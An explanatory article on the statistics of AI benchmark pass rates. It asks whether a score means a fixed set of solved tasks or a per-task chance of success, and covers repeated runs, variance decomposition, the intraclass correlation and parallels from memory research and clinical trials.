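# What an AI pass rate means: a fixed set of solved tasks, or a chance of success on each

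## What does a pass rate of 60% leave unsaid?

Developers and outside researchers test AI systems on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks, and usually report the main result as a single percentage. Some readers take a score of 60% to mean that the model can do six tasks in ten and cannot do the other four, while others take it to mean that the model has a 60% chance of success on each task. The score fits both interpretations equally well, but they lead to different decisions about when to trust the model and whether to retry a failed task.

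### Items, runs and graders

An item is one task, question or prompt in a benchmark, in one exact wording. A run is one attempt by the system at one item, and a grader is whatever decides whether the run succeeded. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, an engineering guide from Claude's developer, Anthropic, calls an item a "task" and a run a "trial". It sorts graders into program code, language models that work from written criteria, and human reviewers.

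In SWE-bench Verified, a widely used test of programming ability, each of the 500 items is a problem reported in a public Python project. The system edits the project's code, and the grader runs the project's tests. A run passes only if the edit makes the failing tests pass without breaking the others. The system is an agent, which consists of a language model and a scaffold, the software that gives the model tools and runs it step by step, so the result depends on both.

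The pass rate, which technical papers often call pass@1, is the share of attempts that the grader marks as successes, averaged over items. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) reports that most papers on agents compute it from one run per item. With one run per item, a published 60% on 500 items means that 300 items passed on their only run.

### Why an item can pass once and fail the next time

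A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is; at 0, the software always takes the most likely token. Most agents run at a temperature above 0, so two runs on the same item soon diverge, and each later token depends on what the model has already written. Bjarnason and colleagues collected 60,000 runs of coding agents on SWE-bench Verified. Pairs of runs on the same item often diverged within the first few percent of their tokens and then followed different strategies.

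Even at a temperature of 0, a model can give different answers to the same request. For *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, engineers at the AI company Thinking Machines sent a Qwen model the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different answers. All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 gave the physicist's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

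Computers round when they add, so the order in which a chip adds a long list of numbers slightly affects the total. That order depends on how many requests the server is processing together, including other customers' requests. A tiny change in a total can change which of two nearly tied tokens the model picks. When the engineers switched to routines that keep the same order at any load, all 1,000 answers were identical, but the server ran more slowly.

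Small differences of this kind affect the scores. Bjarnason and colleagues ran one agent, built on the model Qwen3-32B, through all of SWE-bench Verified ten times at temperature 0, and its pass rate ranged from 19.8% to 25.2%. Some tasks must therefore have passed in some runs and failed in others.

Agents also work in environments that do not respond the same way every time. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* describes this problem on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of tasks that an agent carries out through a command line. Anthropic's cluster shut down any agent's workspace as soon as it exceeded its memory allowance, so a brief spike could end an attempt that was going well. The infrastructure failure rate was 5.8% under strict limits and 0.5% with no cap on resources. Anthropic's engineers also noticed that pass rates drifted with the time of day, probably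 because the model's servers answer more slowly in busy hours, but they did not measure the effect. Graders can add some variation too, since a language model may give different verdicts on the same work.

### The success probability of a single item

Since one run may pass where another fails, the natural thing to ask about an item is how often the system would pass it over many runs. That long-run share is the per-item success probability, p. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, define it formally as the expected value of the grader's verdict, counting a pass as 1 and a failure as 0, over all the runs that a fixed system might produce on that item. It is a fixed number, although nobody usually knows it. Chance enters through the outcome of each run. For a benchmark of M items, the underlying pass rate is the plain average:

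pass rate = (p₁ + p₂ + … + p_M) / M

An observed pass rate is an estimate of this average.

The value of p depends on the set-up and the grader as well as on the model and the item. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, the same Claude model in the same scaffold scored 6 percentage points higher with unlimited resources than under strict limits, partly because some solutions need a lot of memory. In one airline-booking item, Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the booking policy that served the customer better, but the grader marked the run as a failure because the item's author had not foreseen it. When a leading model fails every one of a great many runs at an item, Anthropic advises suspecting a broken item before an incapable agent.

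### Three tables with the same score

Suppose we run an AI system ten times on each of a benchmark's ten items. The results fill a table with a row for each item and a column for each complete run through the benchmark. In the three invented tables below, a filled circle is a pass and a dot is a failure. Each table has 60 passes in 100 attempts.

Here the system always passes the same six items:

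| Item | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | ● | ● | ● | ● | ● | ● | ● | ● | ● | ● | 10 |
| B | ● | ● | ● | ● | ● | ● | ● | ● | ● | ● | 10 |
| C | ● | ● | ● | ● | ● | ● | ● | ● | ● | ● | 10 |
| D | ● | ● | ● | ● | ● | ● | ● | ● | ● | ● | 10 |
| E | ● | ● | ● | ● | ● | ● | ● | ● | ● | ● | 10 |
| F | ● | ● | ● | ● | ● | ● | ● | ● | ● | ● | 10 |
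| G | · | · | · | · | · | · | · | · | · | · | 0 |
| H | · | · | · | · | · | · | · | · | · | · | 0 |
| I | · | · | · | · | · | · | · | · | · | · | 0 |
| J | · | · | · | · | · | · | · | · | · | · | 0 |

Here it passes every item about six times in ten:

| Item | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | ● | ● | · | ● | · | ● | ● | · | ● | · | 6 |
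| B | · | ● | ● | · | · | ● | · | ● | · | ● | 5 |
| C | ● | · | ● | ● | ● | · | ● | ● | · | ● | 7 |
| D | ● | ● | · | · | ● | ● | · | ● | ● | · | 6 |
| E | ● | ● | ● | · | ● | ● | ● | · | ● | ● | 8 |
| F | · | · | ● | ● | · | · | ● | · | · | ● | 4 |
| G | · | ● | ● | ● | · | ● | · | · | ● | ● | 6 |
| H | ● | ● | · | ● | ● | · | ● | ● | ● | · | 7 |
| I | ● | · | · | ● | ● | · | ● | · | · | ● | 5 |
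| J | · | ● | ● | · | ● | ● | · | ● | · | ● | 6 |

And here some items are safe, one is hopeless and the rest lie in between:

| Item | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | ● | ● | ● | ● | ● | ● | ● | ● | ● | ● | 10 |
| B | ● | ● | ● | ● | ● | ● | ● | ● | ● | ● | 10 |
| C | ● | ● | ● | ● | ● | ● | ● | ● | ● | ● | 10 |
| D | ● | ● | ● | ● | ● | ● | · | ● | ● | ● | 9 |
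| E | ● | · | ● | ● | · | ● | ● | ● | · | ● | 7 |
| F | · | ● | ● | · | ● | ● | · | ● | · | ● | 6 |
| G | ● | · | · | ● | · | · | ● | · | ● | · | 4 |
| H | · | · | · | ● | · | ● | · | · | ● | · | 3 |
| I | · | · | · | · | ● | · | · | · | · | · | 1 |
| J | · | · | · | · | · | · | · | · | · | · | 0 |

On the fixed-subset reading of a 60% score, every item has a p of either 0 or 1, and the score is the share of items the system always solves. On the equal-chance reading, every item has a p of 0.6. These are the two extremes, because with an average of 0.6, the values of p are most spread out when all of them are 0 or 1 and least spread out when all are equal. Anything in between is possible, so a full description of a system gives the distribution of p over the items, that is, how many items have a p near 0, how many near 0.1, and so on up to 1.

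Ten runs give only a rough estimate of that distribution. In the equal-chance table, p is 0.6 in every row, but the number of passes ranges from four to eight. An item that passed all ten runs may still have a p somewhat below 1.

A pass rate is an average, so it doesn't show how the chance of success varies from task to task. Milletarì and Kundu give the example of an agent that succeeds with probability 0.2 on one kind of task and 0.8 on another, where three-quarters of the tasks are of the harder kind. Its pass rate is 0.35, but the 0.2 and the 0.8 can't be worked out from that number alone. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, from the US standards agency NIST, reports a real case of equal averages with different spreads. A group of language models averaged roughly 83% on each of two sets of questions, one on reading small tables of data and the other on judging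 whether arguments are logically valid. Their results on the table questions varied more from question to question, and less between attempts at the same question, than their results on the logic questions.

Everyday wording tends to hide whether a pass rate describes a fixed set of solved tasks or a chance of success on each. Anthropic explains a 50% score as succeeding "at half the tasks in the eval" on the first try, which sounds like a fixed subset, although the same guide has just noted that each task has its own success rate. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) writes in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* that the model succeeds "73% of the time" on expert-level hacking exercises. That sounds like an equal chance on each, but the figure is an average over different exercises, each run five times. The research organisation METR is unusual in asking the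 question directly, in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, and it answers "somewhere in between".

### What hangs on the difference

For a user, the fixed-subset reading is in some ways the kinder one. She can learn which jobs the system handles, stop checking those, and do the others herself. Under the equal-chance reading no job is safe to leave alone, but a second attempt is worth making whenever she can recognise a good result. An automation that succeeds four times in five still needs a supervisor, as *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026) points out. A safety evaluator has to think about people who will try again. AISI's tests include The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a company network in 32 steps, and a later version of Mythos Preview completed it in six of ten attempts, AISI reports. That is a 60% belonging to a single item, and an attacker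 who can start over needs only one success. Had the 60% come from a fixed subset of many such attacks, repetition would gain the attacker nothing on the remaining 40%. (Refusal rates, the share of responses to a set of prompts that a grader counts as refusals, carry the same ambiguity.)

Accuracy is also an incomplete basis for choosing between models. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) observes that an agent that fails predictably on particular tasks can have the same accuracy as one that fails at random. The difference matters to a company that has to plan around the failures. A comparison in *AM-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of agents that work from incomplete instructions, gives an idea of the size of such differences. In one condition, GPT-Sol and GLM-5.3 each passed 49.0% of the items at least once in three runs, but GPT-Sol passed 25.5%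 of the items all three times and GLM-5.3 passed 31.3%.

### Questions that are easily confused with this one

Some benchmarks award points for each stage of a task, so an average of 60% could mean that the system gets about 60% of the way through every task and finishes none. In its first ten attempts at The Last Ones, Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps, or 69%, but it reached the end in only three attempts, or 30%. The 30% is an estimate of p, the chance of success, while the 69% measures average progress.

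Partial scores can vary from run to run just as passes do. On an expense-reimbursement task in *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on ordinary business software, one Qwen model scored 0.80 in one run and 0.10 in another, even though the software started in the same state each time.

A confidence interval, the margin of error around a score, shows how precisely the average is known. An interval of 58% to 62% is equally compatible with a system that always solves the same 60% of tasks and one that has a 60% chance on each. Its width also depends on what the evaluator wants to estimate. NIST distinguishes accuracy on the questions in a benchmark from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. More runs can make the estimate of benchmark accuracy as precise as the evaluator wants, but they can't do this for the wider population, because even knowing the exact chance of success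 on every existing question wouldn't show how the system would do on questions nobody has written yet.

A pass rate also doesn't show whether the items resemble real work. METR describes its own tasks as self-contained and well-specified, with success criteria that a program can check, and it found that agents did worse on messier ones. AISI's simulated networks have no active defenders, and setting off an alarm carries no penalty, so the institute declines to say whether Mythos Preview could attack a well-defended system. A p of 0.6 on The Last Ones applies only to that simulation. Milletarì and Kundu note that further attempts at the same tasks will not correct an unrepresentative choice of tasks.

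## Why can one run not tell the two apart, and why can a second?

After one full run, an evaluator has a single pass or failure for each item. If an item that always passes and an item that passes six times in ten both pass, their results look the same. Even 500 results from a large benchmark provably contain no information about how p, the chance of passing, varies from item to item.

### One run per item

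Suppose the evaluator draws the items independently from a large pool, and let p vary over the pool in any way at all, so long as it averages 0.6. She draws one item and runs it once. If its success probability is p, the run passes with probability p. Before the draw she does not know which p she will get, so the chance of a pass is the average over the pool, written E[p]:

P(pass) = E[p] = 0.6

The spread of p has dropped out. Each item gets its own draw and its own run, so the results on n items behave like n tosses of a coin that lands heads 60% of the time. The number of passes follows the binomial distribution:

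P(k passes) = C(n, k) × 0.6ᵏ × 0.4ⁿ⁻ᵏ

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items out of n. In a fixed-subset pool, the only randomness is in which items the evaluator draws, whereas in an equal-chance pool all items are alike and the only randomness is in the runs. Any given list of passes and failures is equally probable in both cases, so no statistical test on that list can distinguish them. Testing more items only narrows the margin of error around the 60%.

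If a benchmark's items are fixed rather than drawn at random, the two readings differ in how much the score should vary between full runs. Under the fixed-subset reading, the score would be exactly 60% every time. Under the equal-chance reading, it would vary on 500 items with a standard deviation of about 2.2 percentage points. One full run gives only one score, so it can't show whether the score varies.

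Knowing something about the tasks, such as their length, helps a little. Say a system passes 24 of 30 short tasks and 6 of 20 long ones, which is 60% overall. If every task had the same chance of success, a split this uneven would be rare, so p is probably higher for short tasks. But one run still can't tell the two readings apart within each group. For example, the system may solve the same 24 short tasks every time, or it may have an 80% chance on each of the 30.

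### A second run

If the evaluator runs every item a second time, independently of the first, an item with success probability p passes both runs with probability p², fails both with probability (1−p)², and changes its result with probability 2p(1−p). The averages of these probabilities across items depend on how widely p is spread, which is why a second run can help tell the two apart. The table gives the expected counts for 100 items with a pass rate of 60%.

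| How p is distributed | Pass both runs | Change | Fail both runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed subset: 60 items at 1, 40 at 0 | 60 | 0 | 40 |
| Mixture: 40 at 1, 40 at 0.5, 20 at 0 | 50 | 20 | 30 |
| Equal chance: all 100 at 0.6 | 36 | 48 | 16 |

In the mixture, the 40 safe items pass both runs and the 20 hopeless ones fail both. Of the 40 items with a one-half chance of passing, about 10 pass both runs, 10 fail both, and 20 pass one and fail the other. In every row, a single full run still scores about 60.

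Under equal chance, the number of changed items has a standard deviation of 5. It varies less in the other rows, so 100 items are enough to tell the three rows apart. A single changed item refutes the strict form of the fixed-subset reading.

The share of items that pass both runs also measures the spread of p directly:

E[p²] = (E[p])² + variance of p

With an average of 0.6, the first term is 0.36. Subtracting it from the shares in the table leaves a variance of 0.24 for the fixed subset, 0.14 for the mixture and 0 for equal chance. Dividing each variance by 0.24, the largest value possible at this pass rate, gives the intraclass correlation. Only one distribution with an average of 0.6 has a variance of 0.24, and only one has a variance of 0, so two runs on enough items can establish either the fixed subset or equal chance.

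*Learning Populations of Parameters* (Tian, Kong and Valiant, 2017) gives an example with coins. Suppose you toss each of many coins twice, and heads-heads, heads-tails, tails-heads and tails-tails each turn up on about a quarter of them. Nearly all the coins must then be close to fair, because any real variation among them would have produced more matching pairs. You can learn very little about any one coin from two tosses, but thousands of such pairs are enough to establish this for the collection as a whole.

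This assumes that the second run starts afresh. If the system kept its first answer in memory, or a server returned a stored copy, every item would give the same result twice, and a system with an equal chance of solving each item would look like one that always solves the same subset.

### Half the pairs learned, or every pair half learned?

Psychologists who studied memory ran into the same problem around 1960. In a standard experiment, people studied a list of pairs, such as three consonants and a digit, and later had to recall the digit when shown the consonants. Suppose they recalled half the pairs after one look. Most theories then held that study strengthens each association gradually, so every pair might be half learned. The alternative was that people learn each pair all at once, and that one look had been enough for half of them.

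Irvin Rock tested this by replacing each pair his subjects failed to recall with a new one before the next trial, while a control group kept its original list. If subjects had already partly learned the pairs they failed to recall, replacing those pairs should have slowed them down. But both groups needed the same number of trials to master their lists, and Rock concluded that learning is all-or-none.

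In 1960, William Estes used essentially the two-run method. *The repetition of errors in recall* (Laming, 2022) describes how people saw eight consonant triples, paired with the digits 1 to 8, once and then took two tests. If every pair is half learned, a pair that someone missed on the first test is as likely as any other to be recalled on the second. If learning is all-or-none, a missed pair was not learned, and the person can get it right on the second test only by a lucky guess.

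The two predictions differ widely. Suppose people know 50 of 100 pairs perfectly and guess the rest with a one-in-eight chance of being right. About 51 pairs will be correct on both tests, 11 on only one and 38 on neither. If all the pairs had an equal chance of recall and the average score were the same, the figures would be 32, 49 and 19. Estes, like Rock, favored all-or-none learning.

Critics replied that differences in difficulty between pairs can produce the same pattern on their own. Suppose strength does grow gradually, but after one look the easy half of the pairs have a 95% chance of recall and the hard half 15%. The expected counts are then about 46, 18 and 36, close to the all-or-none prediction even though nobody has learned anything in a jump. Rock's experiment was open to a similar objection, because the pairs he removed would tend to be the hard ones, leaving his subjects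 with an easier and easier list. Benton Underwood and two colleagues devoted a paper to this problem of item selection in 1962, and Breckenridge and Kooker were still working on the dispute in *On Rock's one-trial learning controversy* (1969).

The critics' point also applies to benchmarks. Two tests can show that the chance of success differs between items, but not why. A large spread in p does not prove that a system has a yes-or-no ability for each task, because a graded ability also produces a large spread when some tasks are easy and others are hard.

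A stricter test of the all-or-none theory needs longer records. In *Application of a Model to Paired-Associate Learning*, Bower (1961) stated the theory as a model with one unknown number, the probability c that a study trial turns an unlearned pair into a learned one. Until a pair is learned, the person guesses its answer. Bower had 29 people learn ten pairs, each with the answer 1 or 2, until they got through the list twice without a mistake. They averaged 1.45 errors per pair, which gives a c of about 0.34. From that value he predicted the learning curve and the distribution of errors over pairs, and the predictions fitted the data well.

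In Bower's model, an error means that the person has not yet learned the pair, but a correct answer may be a guess. So before the last error, a person's answers to a pair should be independent of each other, with a constant chance of being correct. Suppes and Ginsberg tested this in *A fundamental property of all or none models* with data from seven experiments on children forming concepts, adults learning pairs and rats running mazes. The data largely supported the model, although in some experiments the chance of a correct answer changed before the last error.

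Human subjects also remember their earlier answers, so the second test is not independent of the first. Laming reanalysed an experiment in which 36 people saw sets of pictured objects and then, given one feature of an object, had to name three others. On 25% to 30% of the trials where such a repeat was possible, they repeated in full a wrong answer they had given before the previous trial. Guessing would have produced such a match less than 1% of the time. This repetition makes the result on an item look more fixed than it is.

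### Seventy per cent of patients respond

The same ambiguity has cost money in medicine. In *Individual response to treatment*, the statistician Senn (2004) imagines 1,000 patients who each try a new drug once, and it works for 700 of them. The drug may always work for 70% of patients and never for the rest, or it may work for every patient 70% of the time, and the data fit both explanations equally well. Senn complained that researchers assume the first without testing it and then look for the genes that make someone a "responder", which don't exist if there are no stable responders.

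His remedy is to treat the same patients again. In one of his examples, 32 asthma patients each take two drugs in a cross-over trial. 24 of them respond, meaning that one drug beats the other by at least 200 ml on a breathing test. Suppose the researchers repeat the whole trial and again count 24. If response is a lasting trait, the same 24 patients respond both times and the other eight never do. If every patient instead has a 75% chance of responding each time, we would expect 18 to respond twice, 12 once and two never. Both cases give 24 responders in each trial, so the researchers can only tell them apart by comparing each patient's two results.

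The 200 ml cut-off can also make patients who respond identically to the drug look different. Suppose the better drug's true advantage is 250 ml in every patient, and each patient's measurements vary from occasion to occasion with a standard deviation of 100 ml. The difference between two measurements then has a standard deviation of about 141 ml, and Senn calculates that 36% of patients will fall short of 200 ml in a single comparison. A grader that awards a pass above some score can likewise pass one item and fail another identical one.

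*Statistical pitfalls of personalized medicine* (Senn, 2018) describes a trial in which 71 patients each took a lower and a higher dose of the same drug. Twenty responded to both doses, 29 to neither and 14 to the higher dose only. The remaining eight responded only to the lower dose, which makes little sense if response is a fixed property of the patient. Senn attributes this to response varying from one occasion to the next. He also traces a misreading in the literature on ulcer drugs. One treatment healed 96% of patients and another 92%, and a later article took the difference to mean that only one patient in 25 would benefit from the better drug.

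In *Mastering variation* (2016), Senn concluded that there is no sound statistical evidence for the common belief that drug response has a strong personal element. Stable responders may still exist, but hardly anyone has run the trials that would find them. *Response heterogeneity*, a paper on psychiatry and chronic pain, explains that repeated cross-over trials are slow and expensive, may be unethical, and require treatments whose effects wear off between rounds. *The Precision HYpertenSIon Care (PHYSIC) study* is one of the exceptions. Each patient receives four blood-pressure drugs in turn and then repeats two of them, so that the researchers can see whether the drug that worked better the first time does so again. AI evaluators can repeat a test much more easily, since they can usually reset the system and pay only for the computing.

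### What two runs leave open

Two runs per item let us estimate the average and variance of p, an item's chance of passing. Many different distributions share the same average and variance, except at the two extremes, where every item has the same p or every p is either 0 or 1. Suppose half the items in benchmark A have a p of 0.146 and the other half 0.854. In benchmark B, a quarter of the items have a p of 0, half have 0.5 and a quarter have 1. Both benchmarks have a pass rate of 50% and a variance of 0.125, so on either one, 37.5% of items should pass twice, 25% should pass once and 37.5% should fail twice.

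A user would still get very different results from the two. In A, the system solves no item with certainty, and only about 10% of items would pass ten runs in a row. In B, about 25% would, and nearly all of those items never fail. A third run would not tell these two distributions apart, because they also have the same share of items that pass all three runs. A fourth run would, because about 9% of the items in A should pass exactly two of four runs, against 19% in B.

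There is a general rule behind this. The k-th moment of p is the average of pᵏ over the items, so the first moment is the pass rate and the second is the share expected to pass two runs out of two. The probability of exactly s passes in t runs on one item is

C(t, s) × pˢ × (1−p)ᵗ⁻ˢ

and multiplying this out leaves powers of p no higher than t. The results of t runs per item therefore depend only on the first t moments, as Tian and colleagues point out, and contain nothing about the higher ones. With t = 1, only the pass rate is left, which is the single-run result again.

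The evaluator can estimate each of those moments without bias. For the second, they calculate the share of pairs of runs on each item in which both runs passed, then average over items. An item with three passes in four runs has six pairs, and both runs passed in three of them, so it contributes 0.5. Squaring its observed pass rate of 0.75 would give 0.56, and estimates made this way are too high on average.

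*Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Learning Populations of Parameters* (Vinayak, Kong and colleagues, 2019) traces this problem to the psychologist Frederic Lord, who in the 1960s studied large groups of people taking a short test. Each person had an unknown probability of answering a question correctly, and Lord wanted to estimate the distribution of those probabilities from the scores alone. AI evaluators face the same problem, with benchmark items in place of people and runs in place of questions.

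Tian and colleagues measure the error in an estimated distribution of p values as the average distance the items' p values would have to move to turn the estimate into the true distribution. They prove that for any method there are cases where the expected error exceeds 1/(4t), where t is the number of runs, no matter how many items the benchmark has. This bound is 0.25 for one run, 0.125 for two and 0.025 for ten. These are worst cases, and the error may be smaller on real benchmarks. When there are enough items, the error of their own method shrinks in proportion to 1/t.

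Plotting each item's observed pass rate does worse, with an error that shrinks only as 1/√t. It also makes the items look more varied than they are. Under the equal-chance reading in the two-run table, the plot would show 36 items at 100%, 48 at 50% and 16 at zero. A reader might well take this for a mixture of safe, uncertain and hopeless tasks, even though every item has a p of 0.6. Vinayak and colleagues recommend maximum likelihood, which finds the distribution of p that makes the observed counts most probable. They prove that it achieves the best possible rate of error over a wide range of conditions when items far outnumber runs. But they note that many distributions may fit the counts equally well, so a smooth curve produced this way can look more certain than the runs justify.

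### What a clean record proves about one item

Users often care about one particular task rather than a whole benchmark. If the system has passed it k times out of k, how low could p still be? An item with success probability p has a clean record with probability pᵏ. The usual 95% lower bound is the value of p at which a record that good would occur only 5% of the time:

pᵏ = 0.05, so p = 0.05^(1/k)

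| Passes in a row | 95% lower bound on p |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.22 |
| 3 | 0.37 |
| 6 | 0.61 |
| 10 | 0.74 |
| 20 | 0.86 |
| 59 | 0.95 |

So a system that passes six out of six attempts could still have a failure rate of almost 40%, and one that passes ten out of ten could still fail a quarter of the time. Likewise, after ten failures in ten attempts, p could still be as high as 0.26.

The bound uses only the item's own record, but the results on other items can strengthen or weaken that evidence. In the mixture of 40 safe, 40 uncertain and 20 hopeless items, an item that has passed six times out of six is almost certainly safe, because all 40 safe items will have that record and, on average, fewer than one of the uncertain items will. In the equal-chance benchmark, about five items in 100 will also pass six times out of six, but each still has a p of 0.6. An evaluator who assumed the system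 had mastered those five tasks would see it fail them four times in ten in later runs.

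## How is the variation split into two parts?

Two runs per item are enough to estimate how much p, the chance of passing, varies across a benchmark's items. Evaluators judge the size of that variation by comparing it with the variance of a single result, which is exactly the sum of the variance due to differences between items and the variance due to chance within each item.

### One total, two parts

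Suppose an evaluator picks an item at random, runs the system on it once, and records 1 for a pass or 0 for a failure. The average result is the pass rate, μ. Squaring a 1 or a 0 doesn't change it, so the average squared result is also μ. The variance is the average square minus the square of the average, which is μ − μ², or μ(1−μ). At a pass rate of 60%, the variance is 0.24, however p varies across items.

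If the evaluator kept running one particular item instead, the same argument would give a variance of p(1−p). That is zero for an item that always passes or always fails, and it reaches its maximum of 0.25 when p is one half. The average of p(1−p) over all the items is the within-item variance. The variance of p itself is the between-item variance. In terms of E[p²], the average of p² over the items:

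between-item variance = E[p²] − μ²

within-item variance = E[p(1−p)] = μ − E[p²]

E[p²] cancels when we add the two, which leaves the law of total variance for pass/fail results:

μ(1−μ) = Var(p) + E[p(1−p)]

The pass rate fixes the total variance, and the distribution of p determines how it is divided. All of the 0.24 is between items if the model solves a fixed subset, and all of it is within items if every item has the same chance of passing. In the mixture of 40 items that always pass, 40 that pass half the time and 20 that never pass, only the middle 40 vary from run to run. Each has a variance of 0.25, so the within-item variance is 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.10, and the remaining 0.14 is between items.

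Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calls the two parts data variance and prediction variance, while Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, call them epistemic and aleatoric. Changing the settings can move variance from one part to the other. Wang split the variance of the score difference between pairs of models on CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about short programs. Most of the variance was between items at a temperature of 0.2 and within items at 0.8, but the total stayed about the same.

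### The intraclass correlation

The intraclass correlation, or ICC, is the between-item share of the total:

ICC = Var(p) / μ(1−μ)

It is 1 for a fixed subset, 0 under equal chance, and 0.14/0.24 = 0.58 in the mixture.

The name reflects that this share is also the correlation between two runs on the same item. If a pass scores 1 and a fail scores 0, the product of the two scores is 1 only when both runs pass. This happens with probability p² on a given item and E[p²] on an item picked at random. The covariance of the two runs is therefore E[p²] − μ², which is the between-item variance. Dividing it by the variance of a single run, μ(1−μ), gives the correlation.

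In practical terms, the ICC measures how much one result on an item helps predict the next. In the mixture, an item that passed its first run passes the second with probability 0.50/0.60, or 83%. An item that failed its first run passes the second with probability 0.10/0.40, or 25%. The difference is 58 percentage points, which equals the ICC, and this equality holds for any distribution of p.

The same name can also refer to a different ratio. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a textbook chapter on AI measurement, covers how well a benchmark separates one model from another. Its coefficient is the share of variance that lies between models, and differences in item difficulty reduce that share.

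### Estimating the two parts from repeated runs

Nobody knows an item's p, so the evaluator has to work from p̂, the share of its R runs that passed. The estimates are:

within-item variance ≈ average over items of R/(R−1) × p̂(1−p̂)

between-item variance ≈ variance of p̂ across items − (within-item variance)/R

The factor R/(R−1) corrects for the fact that an item tends to look steadier than it is when it has only a few runs. When an item with p = 0.5 is run twice, the two results match half the time, so p̂ is 0 or 1 and p̂(1−p̂) is zero. Otherwise p̂ is 0.5 and p̂(1−p̂) is 0.25. The average is 0.125, half the true value of 0.25, and with R = 2 the factor doubles it. With R = 1 the formula divides by zero, because one run gives no information about the split. Testing many models once each doesn't help either. Stanford AIMS Lab points out that such data show which items are hard in general,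 but can't distinguish a model's particular strength on one item from a lucky run.

The subtraction in the second formula corrects the opposite problem. Luck spreads out the values of p̂ even when p is the same for every item, as we saw for two runs on the equal-chance benchmark. There the values of p̂ have a variance of 0.12, although the true between-item variance is zero. The within-item variance is 0.24, and subtracting half of it from 0.12 gives the correct value of zero.

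Adding items doesn't remove this error, because every item contributes to it in the same direction. Wang checked this on MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. He estimated the variance of the difference between two models from five runs per problem and compared the estimates with reference values from 1,000 runs. Without the correction, the estimate was typically off by 70%, even when he resampled the problems to make a set of 2,000.

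A missing correction may also explain why the ICC estimates in Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues' *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) fell as the number of runs grew. The team ran search agents up to 64 times per question on GAIA, a benchmark of questions that call for tools and web searches. For GPT-5 on the easiest level, the estimated ICC fell from 0.797 with two runs to 0.774 with 64. For GPT-4o on the hardest level, it fell from 0.428 to 0.304. They attribute the decline to regression to the mean, but the formula they print for the between-item variance doesn't subtract the part due to luck. If their 64-run figures for GPT-5 are roughly true, an uncorrected estimate from two runs should be about 0.80, close to the 0.797 they found.

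The subtraction can give a negative estimate, even though a true variance can't be negative. In the invented equal-chance table of ten items and ten runs, the values of p̂ have a variance of 0.013. The within-item estimate is 0.253, and a tenth of that is 0.025, so the between-item estimate is −0.012 and the ICC is −0.05. The estimate is negative here because the ten counts happened to be closer together than chance alone would usually make them. When the true between-item variance is zero, an estimator that is right on average must often be negative.

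Evaluators usually report a negative estimate as zero. That's sensible for a single benchmark, but it makes the average of many estimates slightly too high. Negative estimates are rare when items differ a lot in difficulty. For the companion table, in which some items were safe and one was hopeless, the same arithmetic gives 0.120 within items, 0.135 between them and an ICC of 0.53. Zhou and colleagues ran 16 models five times on 99 programming problems and got no negative estimates. GPT-4.1, one of the 16, had a pass rate of 59.6%, with 0.054 within items and 0.188 between them.

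### Fitting a curve to the chances

The two variances don't show how many items are nearly safe or nearly hopeless. For that, evaluators often assume a shape. In the beta-binomial model, the values of p follow a beta distribution, a family of curves on the range from 0 to 1 with two parameters, α and β. The runs on each item are then independent tosses of a coin with that item's p. The height of the curve at p is proportional to

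p^(α−1) × (1−p)^(β−1)

The beta distribution's average is α/(α+β), and its ICC is 1/(α+β+1). To fit the model, we choose the α and β that reproduce the observed pass rate and ICC. The ICC formula implies that α+β equals the within-item variance divided by the between-item variance, which for the mixture is 0.10/0.14, or about 0.71. The average pass rate is 60%, so α is 60% of that sum, or about 0.43, and β is about 0.29.

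When both parameters are below 1, both exponents in the formula are negative, so the curve is U-shaped, rising steeply towards 0 and 1. Many items are near each end and fewer are in between. At a pass rate of 60%, the fitted curve is a U whenever the ICC is above 0.375. For GPT-4.1 on the programming problems, Zhou and colleagues fitted parameters of 0.17 and 0.11, which give a much deeper U.

The U comes partly from the data and partly from the choice of curve. Our mixture has a large group of items at exactly one half, which a beta curve cannot represent. The fitted curve puts about 36% of items above 0.9, 17% below 0.1 and the other 47% in between. It also has no items at exactly 0 or 1. The curve matches the mixture for two runs by construction, but the error grows with the number of runs. In the mixture, 40% of items pass ten runs in a row. The fitted curve predicts 32%, and its prediction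 keeps falling towards zero with more runs, while the 40 safe items continue to pass.

Zhou and colleagues tested the curve on real results by fitting it to half of their problems and predicting what share of the other half would pass all five runs. The average error was 7.9 percentage points, compared with 7.7 when they assumed the share would be the same as in the first half. Most of the error came from differences between the two halves. The advantage of the curve is that its two parameters, α and β, give a prediction for any number of runs, but when both are far below 1, a small error in the between-item variance changes the fit considerably.

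Wang proposes a one-parameter version, in which α equals the pass rate and β equals 1 − α. The two always add up to 1, which implies an ICC of 0.5 for every model on every benchmark. He found a good fit, but he had pooled the answers of models with similar scores. If those models differ on an item, averaging over them pulls its chance of success towards the middle, so a single model's ICC may well be higher. He also found that stronger models had more items with a chance of success near 0 or 1.

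### Working back from published figures

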